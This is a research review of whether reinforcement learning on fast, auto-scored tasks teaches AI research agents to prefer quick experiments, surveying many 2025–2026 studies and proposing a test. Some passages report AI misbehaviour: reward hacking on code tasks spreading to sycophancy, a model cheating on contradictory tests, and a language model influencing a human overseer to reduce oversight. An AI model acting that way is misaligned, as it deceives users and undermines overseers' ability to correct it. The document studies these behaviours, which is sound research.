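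Even so, the RL-trained 3-billion-parameter models beat much larger prompted models on 8 of the 12 competitions, taking the best of 128 scripts. A model that starts out writing mostly broken code can improve a lot even as it drifts towards quick scripts.

### When every run has the same length

Si and colleagues did not let the model control run time, and it still narrowed its choices. In addition to training a copy of Qwen3-30B on the nanoGPT task, they trained a second copy to propose improvements to a GRPO script that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. The reward was the maths model's accuracy on held-out problems, or zero if the code failed. The unmodified script reaches an accuracy of 0.480.

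On this post-training task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training. On nanoGPT, it rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The reward of the best idea in each round fluctuated on both tasks, with no clear upward trend.

After training, the average proposal still scored below the code it was meant to improve, because failures count as zero. The averages could have risen without any improvement in the ideas. If every working idea merely matched the unmodified code, a rise in the share of working ideas from 53% to 71% would produce the reported averages on the post-training task, and a rise from 63% to 80% would produce those on nanoGPT. Si and colleagues also describe the nanoGPT result as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these numbers are the reciprocals of the average reward, so they include the failures too.

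The ideas also became much less varied. At the start, 51 of the 128 nanoGPT proposals either replaced one standard method of rescaling the network's internal signals with another (RMSNorm with LayerNorm) or averaged the network's weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 did. Both ideas are reasonable, and weight averaging was part of the best recipe that Claude Opus 4.5 found in the separate evolutionary search, but a researcher learns almost nothing from testing either one for the hundredth time.

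The model's reasoning before each proposal shortened rapidly on both tasks, while the proposals themselves stayed about the same length. Si and colleagues found that, during the first 20 rounds, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning failed more often than the 30% with the shortest. They suggest that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which the coding system then failed to implement, so training favoured short reasoning. The evidence is only a correlation, but it fits with the algorithm giving the reasoning and the idea the same credit.

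With run time fixed, the model was drifting towards ideas that were easy to implement rather than quick to run. A different model wrote the code, so the drift was towards ideas that this coder could implement easily, and coders vary widely in what they can implement. In tests without RL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully implemented 84% of its own ideas for the post-training task, while GPT-5 implemented only 42% of Sonnet's. A stronger coding system would fail less often, so the model would have less incentive to keep its ideas simple.

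A fixed run time can still favour some kinds of idea over others. A method that slows each training step gets fewer steps in 25 minutes, and the score may not reflect benefits that appear only late in training. The reward therefore favours methods that help early, although the model doesn't control how long anything runs. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the best ideas at this scale may not help at a larger one. It is hard to tell from the counts whether favouring early benefits contributed to the narrowing.

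Their results from the evolutionary search suggest that RL would also push stronger models towards adjusting settings. GPT-5's ideas for changing nanoGPT's algorithms had an average loss of 3.894, against 3.254 for its ideas that only changed settings. But its best algorithmic idea reached 3.170, a lower loss than the 3.195 from its best change of settings. On these figures, RL that optimizes the average result would favour changing settings, but a search for the single best result would not.

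### Three attempts to stop the narrowing

Si and colleagues tried three remedies, all on the post-training task:

- They added a random sample of earlier ideas and their results to the prompt in each round. The reward did not improve significantly.
- They paid a bonus for longer output, capped at 0.3. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not rise.
- They penalised proposals that shared many words with those of the previous round. Proposals did not grow more alike, and the reward rose, though not markedly faster than in the main run.

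The researchers stopped all three experiments early because they saw no clear gains, so these are weak tests. The length bonus was also crude. Its cap exceeded the average accuracy at the start of training, so the model could earn as much reward by writing more as by having a typical idea.

Of the three remedies, the penalty on shared words seems to have worked best. It kept the wording varied without obviously lowering the reward, although two descriptions of the same idea can share few words. The remedies were not tried on nanoGPT, where the count of 119 out of 128 comes from, so nobody knows whether the penalty would have prevented that collapse. All three remedies also kept the main reward as an average over attempts, which the theory suggests is a large part of the problem.

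### When the reward charges for time

Tian and Yang trained their reward-rate agent to be quick and compared it with one trained by ordinary RL on the score alone. On the Kaggle competitions, both agents had a time limit of ten minutes per script, or 20 for four of them. Both prompts asked the agent to keep run time low by training on part of the data or using fewer features, and told it how long its earlier script had taken. The agents differed in their reward and in which earlier scripts they were given to revise. The reward-rate agent revised scripts that scored well after a penalty for run time, and the ordinary agent revised those with the best scores.

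The reward-rate agent's average score was 19.2% higher at the final time budget, excluding the competitions with the largest and smallest improvements. The budget covers the total run time along a chain of revisions, so an agent that writes faster scripts can fit in more revisions. That is a fair measure for someone with a deadline, but it can't show whether the agent would do better or worse without one.

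Tian and Yang give an example script from each agent in a competition to identify who wrote horror stories. The ordinary agent's script built 1,200 boosted trees on two types of feature, took 13 seconds and had a prediction error (log loss) of 0.727. The reward-rate agent's script used logistic regression on simple counts, took five seconds and had an error of 0.469. The quick script was clearly better, even though its method had counted as a poor solution in the pizza competition. Favouring logistic regression was good judgment here and slightly poor judgment there, so a preference for a fast method is not by itself evidence of bad taste.

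Both scripts used only about 1% or 2% of the ten minutes available, so the time limit did not keep them short. The prompt may have done so, and the time penalty may also have shortened the reward-rate agent's script. Better scripts were probably possible, since the best script in the Yang, He-Yueya and Liang study reached an average error of 0.404 on the same competition with a smaller model.

In Tian and Yang's nanoGPT task, where the goal is to reach a loss of 3.28 quickly, the ordinary agent's reward also depended on speed. The agent lost a point for every second and earned 20 points for every 0.001 below the target, within a cap. The reported gain of 85.7% therefore comes from comparing two ways of rewarding speed. The gain is in the margin below 3.28, so lowering the loss from 3.273 to 3.267 would count as a gain of 85.7%. The result comes from two repetitions of ten updates each.

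The nanoGPT set-up had safeguards against the narrowing that Si and colleagues saw. The prompt's instructions were to propose a new mechanism, such as faster low-level code or a different optimiser, and not just change a single setting. Half of the slots for revising earlier scripts went to the scripts with the largest edits. In the published example, the agent proposes five changes, from loading data in the background to rewriting part of the optimiser. Tian and Yang don't report how varied the proposals were overall, so it is unclear how well these rules worked.

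They describe clear differences in run time between the two agents' scripts, but they give no averages from before and after training, and they compare quality only within a time budget. The results therefore don't show whether the time penalty in training became a lasting one, *λ*. An experimenter could test this by removing the request for efficiency and the reported run times from both trained agents' prompts and allowing each script a day to run. If the reward-rate agent kept writing five-second scripts on competitions where the ordinary agent gained from longer ones, its training would have left it with a preference for short runs.

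### Shorter attempts without a preference

A fall in length during RL can also mean that the agent is wasting less effort. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes RL for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. During training, the average number of turns per attempt fell from about 30 to 24 and the average length of the text from about 18,000 tokens to 12,000, while performance improved. This happened because the agent stopped getting stuck in loops, repeating the same actions until it filled its context window. The share of attempts cut off for this reason fell from about 28% to 2%.

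These loops could account for the whole change. If the 26% of attempts that no longer overran were the only ones that got shorter, each would have had to lose about 23 turns, which is plausible for an agent stuck in a loop.

Web search differs from running experiments, but the same explanation could account for part of the fall in run times in the Kaggle studies. A small model that learns to drop a pointless search over settings will write faster scripts without coming to prefer quick experiments. This can't fully explain the pizza result, because the one-second script scored lower than the slower alternatives. To distinguish cutting wasted work from preferring quick experiments, a study would have to log each experiment's score, type and run time, and check whether the agent also dropped slow experiments that were worth running.

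### From a habit on one task to a preference

These experiments trained each model on just one problem, but a preference has to apply to more than one. Si and colleagues used a single prompt throughout each run, so training could have made the model more likely to answer that prompt with "average the weights" without changing what it would suggest for any other. The same goes for logistic regression in the pizza competition. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang leave generalisation to new tasks for future work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) finds that most work on automated AI research also measures progress within a single problem.

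The models also had little opportunity to choose slow experiments. They wrote one script or one idea at a time and never planned a series of experiments in which a small pilot might lead to a long run. The longest time limit that any of the studies states is 25 minutes. None of the studies offered a trained model free compute and no deadline, or tested the same model before and after RL on a choice between a quick experiment and a more valuable slow one.

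Small models may be a poor guide to larger ones as well. Much of the pressure in these studies came from broken code, and larger models break their code less often. But a larger model trained on thousands of short tasks also has more opportunity to learn something general from them. These experiments don't show which of these opposing effects matters more.

These experiments give some support to the idea that the reward, and not just a lack of control, shapes what a model learns about time. In the pizza competition, the model chose its own run times, received quick scores and moved towards quick scripts, as the reward account predicts. But the serious consequences of failure would also have pushed it towards quick scripts, and the study included no model whose run times were chosen for it.

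### Whether a learned time limit counts

An agent trained under a tight time limit might keep running small experiments after the limit is removed. Faraday, which Falck and colleagues trained on hour-long replication tasks, is a natural case. Scaling down an experiment that would not fit in the hour was the right decision on those tasks, so it may seem unfair to call the habit a bias.

Whether the habit counts for the hypothesis depends on what the agent knows about its new situation. If nobody tells it that the limit has changed, it has good reason to expect another hour and plan accordingly. The habit counts if the agent knows it has a week and free compute, could manage the longer experiment, and still shrinks it when the full version is worth more. Its reluctance is then *λ*, the extra penalty it puts on delay. The habit still counts even though it began as a sensible response to scarcity,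 and even if the agent now underrates long experiments because they used to time out.

The cause still matters for deciding what to change. If agents trained on equally checkable tasks, with time limits ranging from a minute to several days, showed no reluctance to run long experiments, the cause would be the uniformly short limits rather than automatic scoring. Developers could then keep their verifiable tasks and vary the time allowed.

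Faraday's published test does not settle this, because its tasks keep the same limits on time and hardware, even though they come from a different field, the use of AI in the natural sciences. The prompt states the time limit, so an experimenter could change it to a week, supply the hardware to match, and see whether Faraday runs larger experiments.

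## Transfer experiments: whether trained preferences carry over to new tasks

No published study seems to have trained an agent on fast research tasks and then checked whether it turns down slower, more valuable experiments elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from models that learned some other preference, such as avoiding gambles, and then faced decisions unlike those in training. The preference sometimes carried over to very different decisions, but in other cases it disappeared when the experimenters changed the format of the question.

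### From gambles with money to GPU-hours

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to be cautious with their own resources. They wanted the models to be cautious enough to take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but not so cautious that they would take a sure $5 over a 75% chance of $600. They wrote a first-person description of an agent with this degree of caution and trained each model to answer as if the description were always in its prompt.

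For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues trained the same models with three existing methods, using only multiple-choice questions about small sums of money. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitated 1,000 worked answers. Tie-training did the same, except that two or three options tied for best in 300 of the questions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used 600 pairs of answers, one cautious and one not. They then tested every model on larger sums and other resources. The table shows how often Gemma-4-12B chose the option that matched the target degree of caution.

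| Training | Larger sums of money | GPU-hours | Lives saved | A user's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 19% | 16% | 23% |
| SFT | 66% | 74% | 52% | 73% |
| Tie-training | 59% | 83% | 51% | 78% |
| DPO | 11% | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Written description (best version) | 86% | 75% | 32% | 57% |

SFT and tie-training used no questions about computing time, but the resulting caution carried over fully to choices about GPU-hours. This is encouraging for the hypothesis, since research agents use computing time. But the result depended heavily on the model. In the larger Gemma-4-31B, SFT raised the share of cautious choices from 14% to 47% for money, but only from 23% to 28% for GPU-hours. In Qwen3.8-27B, it changed both shares by less than a percentage point.

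The 75% in the bottom row is weaker evidence of transfer because the written description includes compute among the resources to be careful with, and some of the training prompts involved allocating compute for research. Under the description, the model should also follow a user's own attitude to risk, which may be why its caution carried over less to a user's money than the SFT model's did.

The format of the question also mattered. Models trained with the three existing methods had learned caution on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked them to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, they often reused the layout of their training answers and put the whole budget on the gamble. A research agent rarely gets a menu, so a preference for quick experiments that appeared on a questionnaire might not appear in its work, and the reverse is also possible.

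These models learned caution from deliberate training, but the hypothesis is about an unintended preference, so a side effect in the same study is more relevant. Dhoot and colleagues also gave the models questions on "myopic reward", which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes as choices between smaller immediate rewards and larger delayed ones. The description of the cautious agent contains nothing about delay, but after training on it, all four models chose the immediate reward more often on average. In Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from 55% to an average of 68% across 12 versions of the description.

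Part of that rise was unrelated to caution. A control version of Qwen3.5-9B learned the character of a caretaker of a small-town mineral collection, and its rate rose to 63%. Two other controls used rewrites of one of the cautious descriptions, one neutral about risk and the other risk-seeking. Both reached 57%, compared with 72% for the cautious original, so caution seems to have raised the rate further in this model. In Gemma-4-12B, the same cautious description left the rate unchanged at about 24%.

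Even where the rise is real, it may have a cause other than impatience. An agent that places little value on money beyond the first few hundred dollars gives up very little by taking the smaller sum today. In the earlier notation, its *V*(slow) − *V*(quick) has shrunk, and its *λ* may be unchanged.

Other evidence suggests that attitudes to risk are general traits. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six models by their attitude to risk on three quite different tasks. Excluding Grok 4, the models ranked in the same order on all three. How strongly the models responded to changes in risk was less consistent. The study compared finished models, so it can't show whether training on one task would have changed a model's rank on all three.

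### Cheating that spreads from code

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. It is a closer parallel than risk aversion because RL on tasks scored by a program is known to cause it.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to exploit its reward in one area and measured its behaviour in others. Training the model to game code tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming code tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. This fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' (2025) finding that reward hacking spreads beyond the setting where a model learned it.

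The countermeasures transferred less evenly. A defence trained against sycophancy also cut the average length of padded answers from 347 tokens to 178, but it reduced the gaming of code tasks only from 61.3% to 48.2%. Detectors trained on sycophancy and tested on padding, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, but transfers involving code scored only 0.55 to 0.62. A habit can therefore carry over to a new area and look different enough there for a detector to miss it.

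*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests transfer between more similar tasks, from some coding tasks to others. The researchers used RL to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments where it could cheat, then tested it on coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A model can pass such tests only by cheating or by writing code for the special cases. Teaching some versions of the model a character with set rules or values before RL did not prevent the hacking. A general disposition learned earlier may therefore give little protection against what RL later rewards.

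How much this tells us about quick experiments depends on why cheating spreads. Flattering a user and gaming a test are both ways to get approval without earning it, and a model could learn that general strategy from either one. Running a ten-minute experiment is honest work. Models might treat it as a case of a similar strategy, such as getting a score with the least effort, but no one has shown that they do.

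### Training that acts on length

Models trained with a time penalty can keep writing shorter answers after the penalty is gone. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models on maths problems with a discount that reduced the reward for a correct answer the longer it took to write. On school-level problems from GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's average answer shrank from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH set, its average answer shrank from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy fell from 64.8% to 64.6%. Two larger models also wrote shorter answers on datasets they hadn't trained on.

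Those models still gave short answers during the test, when length was no longer penalized. A lasting *λ* would produce this pattern, but the study can't establish one, because the short answers were about as good as the long ones. Writing fewer tokens is also very different from declining to wait a week for a result.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, with the aim that they would not resist being switched off. The reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent does best by varying the length and collecting as much as it can within each run.

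*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied this reward to neural-network agents that collect coins in small grids, and to the language model Llama-3.2-3B, which answered multiple-choice questions about such grids. For comparison, the study also trained both kinds of agent on ordinary reward. The grid agents trained on ordinary reward chose one run length with near certainty in grids they had never seen. The language model trained on ordinary reward chose the longer run in all 1,000 test questions, where the coins were worth more than any in training.

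Cullen and colleagues count any consistent choice as a preference, so by their definition ordinary RL had taught these agents preferences about run length. But for the language model, the best coin always required the longer run, so it may have been choosing the coin and ignoring the length. Distinguishing these explanations would require some test questions in which the shorter run leads to the better coin.

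The special reward worked as intended on new questions of the same kind. Llama chose the longer run 436 times and the shorter one 564 times, and always took the better coin available for that length. The researchers also tested the model on a less familiar problem, in which it could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer and so reducing oversight. The ordinary model did this in 91% of cases and the specially trained one in 47%. Random choice between the two options would give about 50%, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the model no longer had a preference about run length or had learned to answer such questions at random.

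Run length in these studies is the number of steps before shutdown, which differs from feedback delay. Still, the studies show that RL can change a language model's choices about run length and that the change carries over to new questions.

### How language models weigh delay

The standard way to measure time preference is to force a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains that this separates the preference from effort, attention and planning. All the studies of this kind described below use sums of money as rewards.

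In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, to find how much later money each model treated as equal to the $1,000. GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. For example, a model that follows such a curve and values money a year away at 62.5% of its face value would value money five years away at 25%, compared with about 10% under a constant yearly rate. The hyperbolic curve fit larger models better than smaller ones.

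Other models choose less consistently. A sensible chooser waits more often when the premium for waiting is higher and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not show this pattern, including several "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Developers commonly use RL to train the thinking versions of models, so comparing them with ordinary versions is the nearest thing to a test of how RL affects time preference. But the versions can differ in other training too, and a model that doesn't respond consistently to delay has no clear *λ* to compare.

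These questions also may not measure a model's own preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model, after answering a set of them, wrote that it had no preferences of its own and had worked out what an impatient human would do. It added that a rational actor with no time preference would always wait for the larger sum. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are not always accurate, but this one is plausible because the questions come from a famous type of psychology experiment. RL could change which experiments a model runs without changing its answers about money.

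Some evidence suggests that different choices about time have a common basis inside a model. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, compared Qwen3-32B's internal activity on short-term and long-term answers and extracted the direction in which they differed. Pushing the model's activity along this direction, a technique called steering, changed how large a later payment had to be before the model chose it over an earlier one. The effect was strong whether they steered toward short-term or long-term answers, and it appeared on money questions that were not used to find the direction. Moderate steering also improved one measure of performance on a travel-planning test.

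If RL on fast tasks pushed a model in the same direction, it could affect many kinds of decisions at once. No one seems to have checked whether RL does this. Measuring the model's position along this direction before and after RL would take few resources for a researcher with both copies.

### The missing test

A direct test would use RL to train two copies of the same model, one on research tasks where quick experiments earn the best scores and the other on matched tasks where slow experiments do. The original model and both copies would then choose between pairs of new experiments, given each experiment's cost, delay and expected value.

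Training the second copy on tasks that actually run slowly would take years. A faster option is to run the slow experiments once and store the results. During training, the software would return a stored result immediately and tell the model that three days had passed. This leaves out the effects of crashes and of quick attempts finishing first, so it would test only what the model learns from the rewards. The two sets of tasks should also match in difficulty, failure rate and number of updates, since the mineral-collection control shows that even irrelevant training can shift answers about delay.

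A typical question might offer one experiment that takes an hour and is worth 10 points, and another that takes 25 hours and is worth 16. With free compute and no deadline, an agent with sound judgment takes the slow one. If a model chooses each of them half the time, its surcharge is

*λ* = (16 − 10) / (25 − 1) = 0.25 points per hour.

Varying the values and delays would show whether a single *λ* fits all of a model's choices. In some pairs, the quick experiment should be the better one, to detect a model that has learned to always pick the slower one. Other pairs should have equal delays, to check that the model responds to value at all.

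Earlier studies suggest several precautions:

- The stated values should be certain, with separate questions to measure the model's attitude to risk, because training in caution also shifted choices about delay.
- Each pair should appear in several wordings and in both orders. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that the risk preferences of the 12 models they tested were not stable across prompts, although the models did reject options that were plainly worse.
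- Questions should ask the model to decide for a project it is running, so that it is less likely to predict what a typical person would say.
- A separate question should ask which experiment is worth more. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which compares cheating before and after RL, counts cheats only among solutions that passed the visible tests, because a failed solution reveals nothing about how a model gets its reward. In the same way, the analysis should count a quick choice only if the model had rated the slow experiment higher.

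The starting model also needs checking. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models behaved consistently with standard theories of risk, while models with only pretraining and models trained by RL on human feedback fit none of the theories tested. A model whose choices about delay were similarly erratic before training would make a poor baseline.

Suppose the starting model picks the quick experiment 50% of the time on the chosen pairs, and training on fast tasks raises this to 60%. Detecting that shift with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 385 independent choices from each checkpoint (a saved version of the model). Repeating one question 385 times would not be enough, because the answers would not be independent. If the questions came in groups of ten variants, with a correlation of 0.2 between answers in a group, the test would need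 about 1,080 choices from each checkpoint.

These numbers cover only the noise in a model's answers. Two RL runs with the same settings can also produce models with different habits, so each type of training needs several runs. Cullen and colleagues used five. The runs must also be long enough, because the Gemma models in the caution study changed little over their first few million tokens of training and then sharply.

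| Quick choices after training on fast tasks | Quick choices after training on slow tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Stay the same or fall | Fast tasks raised *λ* |
| Rise | Rise by as much | Something common to both kinds of RL, not the speed of the tasks |
| Stay the same | Fall | Slow tasks taught patience, and fast tasks taught nothing about delay |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | Both habits stayed within their training tasks, or training was too short |

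Models' stated choices may not match their behaviour in real work, so a smaller follow-up should have the same models run a project. Each model would get a working directory and a job queue but no list of options, and would have to estimate each experiment's value from earlier results. The stored results would make this practical, as long as the models proposed experiments that someone had already run.

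## Observation: how frontier agents spend time on a set research problem

Several groups have given already trained agents a fixed research problem and a fixed budget, and recorded how the agents spent their time. A preference for quick experiments might appear in these records as small experiments, abandoned long runs or hours without progress.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks when time was short, and worse when it was long. Agents would show this pattern if they ran only quick experiments, but also if they lost track of their work after a few hours. Newer studies examine more closely how agents use the time they are given.

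### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the task, describes an experiment in words and interprets the result. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the Researcher gains nothing from being a good programmer and has less reason to avoid experiments that are hard to code.

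The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and protecting a model against hostile prompts. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The Researcher can do any amount of thinking while the GPU is idle. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same Coder and the same budgets. The best human attempt at each task is the expert baseline.

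The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the GPU-hours an expert needs to reach a score divided by the GPU-hours the model needs. If the expert takes 40 GPU-hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed roughly 2.8 GPU-hours to reach the score o1 reached in 40.

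| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% CI) | Final score (expert = 1) | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 |
| Human experts (best per task) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 (0.27–0.95) | 0.75 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44.0 |
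| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 22.5 |

Final scores are scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1. Opus 5.5 finished slightly ahead of the experts using less than half the compute, although the uncertainty is wide because results vary so much between tasks.

The multiplier rewards speed, even when a slower agent gets a better final result. Suppose one agent matches the expert's final score after 10 hours and then stalls, while another spends 30 hours on a single large experiment and finishes far ahead. Measured directly against the expert, the first agent gets a multiplier of 4 and the second gets 1.3. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing each model with a reference near its own level (GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0) and then converting the result. Even so, an agent with a mild preference for quick experiments could earn a high multiplier, so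 a high multiplier is not evidence of patience.

### What the models did with 40 hours

No agent in this study could stop early, because the rules required the Researcher to use the whole GPU budget and the software enforced this. The results can therefore only show whether the later hours were useful.

Older models often made no further progress after 30 GPU-hours. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved the test score of their chosen solution after that point, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. With six runs per task, that is about 10 of 48 runs for GPT-5 and 18 of 42 for Fable 5.1, which refused one of the tasks. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. Runs on the same task tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Jaffe and Sherburn give no matching figure for the experts, so it is hard to say whether 43% is low.

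Older models such as o1 often struggled to improve much on their first working solution. They typically spent the remaining time on hyperparameter sweeps, trying different settings of the same method. They might have done this because they had a short-horizon preference, since a sweep is easy to describe and score, or because they had run out of ideas.

However, Opus 5.5 proposed only about 24 experiments per run, or one for every 1.7 GPU-hours, while the best human experts proposed about 49, or one for every 0.8. This may not mean that Opus 5.5 preferred longer experiments, because everything the Researcher asks for in one request counts as one experiment. Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into each request, whereas the humans usually changed one thing at a time. If Opus 5.5 also bundled runs, its individual training runs may have been no longer than the humans'. The number of experiments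 doesn't track skill either, since o1 proposed about as few as the best models.

A side experiment suggests that the working arrangement strongly affects how many runs an agent makes. Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself, with the same GPU budget. It made roughly three times as many training runs as it did when it had to describe each experiment to the Coder. If it used its full budget both times, its runs were about a third as long when it worked alone. Its compute multiplier barely changed (0.80 alone, 0.84 with the Coder). The same model can therefore appear to prefer small experiments or not, depending on how much effort it takes to request one.

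Models also skipped a kind of experiment that the experts valued, which was repeating a training run with a new random seed to see how much the score varies by chance. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed transcripts and found that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, though they gave no count. A dislike of slow experiments can't explain this, because a repeat takes no longer than the original and is just as easy to score. A habit of pursuing the score might explain it, because a repeat seldom raises the score.

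The solutions were conventional. Another model, Claude Fable 5.0, classified 540 final submissions by whether they tuned an existing recipe, combined known parts, modified a part or invented one. It classified none as invented. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, including failed and rejected ones, found no inventions either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were classified as tuned, 72% as combined, 8% as modified and none as invented. The lack of inventions may therefore reflect the limit of 40 hours on one GPU more than anything about the models.

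### Hiding the score and forcing the model to think

An agent that relies on quick scores should perform worse without them. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher received no validation data or scores and was told only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

Neither drop was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the share of the multiplier that remained is 19% to 104% for Opus 5.0 and 13% to 110% for Opus 4.5. People would also do worse without a way to tell good solutions from bad ones, but the experts never attempted these versions, so it is unclear whether they would have lost as much.

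The models' response is more informative than the size of the drop. In almost every run, they built their own test set. Opus 5.0 often assembled one from public data that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Both models thus recreated a quick check. Good researchers do this too, so the behavior could reflect either sound judgment or a learned attachment to scores.

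Normally the Researcher could sleep until an experiment finished. In another variation, Opus 5.0 could not sleep until it had produced 200,000 tokens of thought and other output or the experiment had ended. Before this change, the model had not been using its waiting time to think, even though thinking used no GPU time.

Opus 5.0 was an estimated 1.38 times as compute-efficient with forced thinking on the six tasks in this comparison (95% CI 0.86 to 2.18), and it cost 53% more. The interval includes no improvement, but the change in behaviour was clearer. The model wrote numerical predictions before seeing results, listed conditions under which it would cancel an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, up from about 1.3, but proposed roughly the same number. If the gain is real, it seems to come from choosing and stopping experiments better,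 not from running larger ones.

An agent's experiments may therefore look hasty because it doesn't plan between them, which the harness can change, rather than because it prefers to avoid delay.

### What "impatience" means in two benchmarks

Two studies of older agents list impatience among the observed failures. The term covers several behaviours, so the findings support the hypothesis less directly than they seem to.

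*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) contains five tasks built from machine learning papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. Each task leaves out the paper's new method but keeps the data, the evaluation code and the earlier methods, which the agent must try to beat with a method of its own. An agent running on GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 of model use for each run. It succeeded in 1 of 15 runs, on a task about explaining predictions from time series. In that run it beat the earlier method on one of two measures and fell short on the other, for an average gain of 11.5%.

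Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not help, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. A tight budget alone therefore doesn't explain the plateau. Garikaparthi and colleagues link it to the agent losing track of its work as its context filled up, which would make extra hours useless.

Their list of failures defines "impatience and premature convergence" as finding one approach that runs and then patching it instead of trying alternatives. That describes a narrow search, which an agent could also carry out with week-long experiments. They checked more than 20 runs on one task, continual learning, and every run used variations of the same method.

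Garikaparthi and colleagues also mention impatience in the everyday sense. In "a few instances" among more than 35 runs, models expressed impatience and even talked about taking risks to meet the time limit. The researchers give no count, but three or four instances would be about one run in ten, and those agents did have a deadline.

A technical failure can easily look like a preference in individual cases. One agent launched three training jobs in parallel, saw empty logs and cancelled all three after 52 minutes, apparently because it had concluded that they were dead. Another agent, in the Claude Code harness, noticed that a log file had stopped changing, decided that the output was probably delayed, and kept waiting. The training had crashed, and the agent went on checking the file over eight hours. The first agent gave up too early and the second waited far too long because neither could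 tell whether its job was running.

The materials-science task comes closer to a choice between quick and slow work. The original researchers had collected thousands of documents, built a new dataset and fine-tuned a model on it. The agents always wrote text-matching rules instead. Rules are quick to write and test, so this choice is consistent with a learned preference for quick experiments. The 12-hour limit could also explain it, because rules are a sensible choice when an agent may not be able to build a good dataset in that time.

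The clearest case comes from *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 tasks on language-model research. (Its software platform is called ResearchGym but is unrelated to the other project of that name.) The agents could use eight-GPU servers and could put themselves to sleep while a job ran. In the example that Wu and colleagues label impatience, an agent had started a training run that would take about 10 hours. It killed the run even though it knew it had roughly 21 hours left, reasoning that time and scored submissions were limited and that a simpler approach might train faster.

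This looks much like the effect of *λ*, because the long run would have left 11 hours to spare. But it doesn't meet two conditions of the definition, because the agent had a deadline and lacked strong evidence that the slow run would produce the better model. We also can't tell from one run what the cancelled training would have achieved. Wu and colleagues judge that the decision hurt the result, but they present it as one of four illustrative failures and give no rate when discussing it.

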